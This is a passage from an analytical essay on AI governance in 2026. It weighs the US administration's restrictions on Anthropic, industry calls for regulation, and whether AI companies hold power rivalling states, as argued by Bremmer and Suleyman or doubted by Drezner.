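In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". The institute is libertarian, so Thierer was not fond of Biden's approach, but he worried about how the government would treat companies out of political favour. The administration also proposed a system for vetting models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry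 that had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was now reeling, and said some in it longed for Biden-style regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules back* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Politico report that executives who had supported deregulation considered the ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

Their change of position makes commercial sense, because a company can plan around a published threshold but not around a president's opinion of its chief executive.

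The restrictions on Anthropic may have helped its rivals, but these accounts include no report of a rival asking for them. Favouritism fits the facts better than the capture theory does. If a president can reward or punish companies one at a time, each has a reason to court him, and none can be sure that the favour will last. Musk had already found this out. He ran Trump's cost-cutting programme while keeping his companies, and American diplomats pressed countries such as the Gambia to license his Starlink satellite service, but he left in May 2025 after a public feud with the president. Erin Lockwood, who describes these events in the forum to which Drezner contributed, thinks that Musk's power went well beyond regulatory capture but depended on Trump's whims.

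The September call for slower AI development revived the older suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The warning is fair because a slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead, although they could not get one with Trump opposed.

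### Do AI companies hold power of their own?

The political analyst Ian Bremmer thinks that theories centred on governments overlook the new power of technology companies. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he argued that a few very large companies had become powerful enough to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. He calls the result a "technopolar" world. In August 2023 he and Mustafa Suleyman extended the argument to AI in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They reasoned that AI companies control the technology and understand it better than officials do, so rules made without them would fail. They wanted companies to take part in international governance alongside governments. Suleyman had an interest in companies getting this role, because he was then running an AI start-up, Inflection.

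Drezner is not known to have responded to this proposal; the attack he quoted in 2023 was on their Big Bang comparison. But "The winner's intellectual curse" argues that states are more durable than companies. None of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980, and only one of the ten largest in 2000, was still on the list in 2025. For countries ranked by the size of their economies, the overlap with 2025 was 80% for the 1980 list and 100% for the 2000 list. These figures show that any one company's dominance is likely to pass, but companies as a group could still be powerful, since a new firm can take over the same kind of power from an old one.

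Other scholars take a position between these two. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, also writing in the forum, argue that governments often conscript technology firms into national security projects, so a company's strength can serve the state. Bradford (2026), in *How technology is reshaping the world order*, likewise describes the companies as both vastly influential and central assets for governments.

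The events of 2026 give each side something:

- **The Pentagon dispute.** Anthropic's resistance to the largest military buyer in the world fits Bremmer and Suleyman's view. But no company could answer the supply chain designation with a penalty of its own.
- **The June order.** Voluntary testing depends on the companies' consent. This is good evidence for Bremmer and Suleyman, although the administration had chosen not to compel anyone.
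- **The restrictions on Anthropic's models.** These support a state-centred view most clearly, because one of the leading developers could not prevent them.
- **The September call for a slowdown.** Three chief executives could start a national debate, but could not obtain the policy they wanted.
- **The November midterm elections.** The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* saw in them a growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley's vision. Voters can turn that into rules only through governments, which again favours the state-centred view.

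On balance, the year's events fit Drezner's emphasis on states better than Bremmer and Suleyman's description, at least in the United States. Companies decided what to build, which determined the problems regulators faced, but the federal government decided whether to restrain the companies. A smaller country's government would have had much less leverage over them, and Bremmer and Suleyman's description may fit its position well.

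One can also accept their description without accepting their recommendation. Governments need to know what AI companies know, but they can find out without sharing decisions with them. Biden's order had already tried requiring the companies to report. That would work only if officials could understand the reports and the requirement had a legal basis that the next president could not remove on the first day in office.
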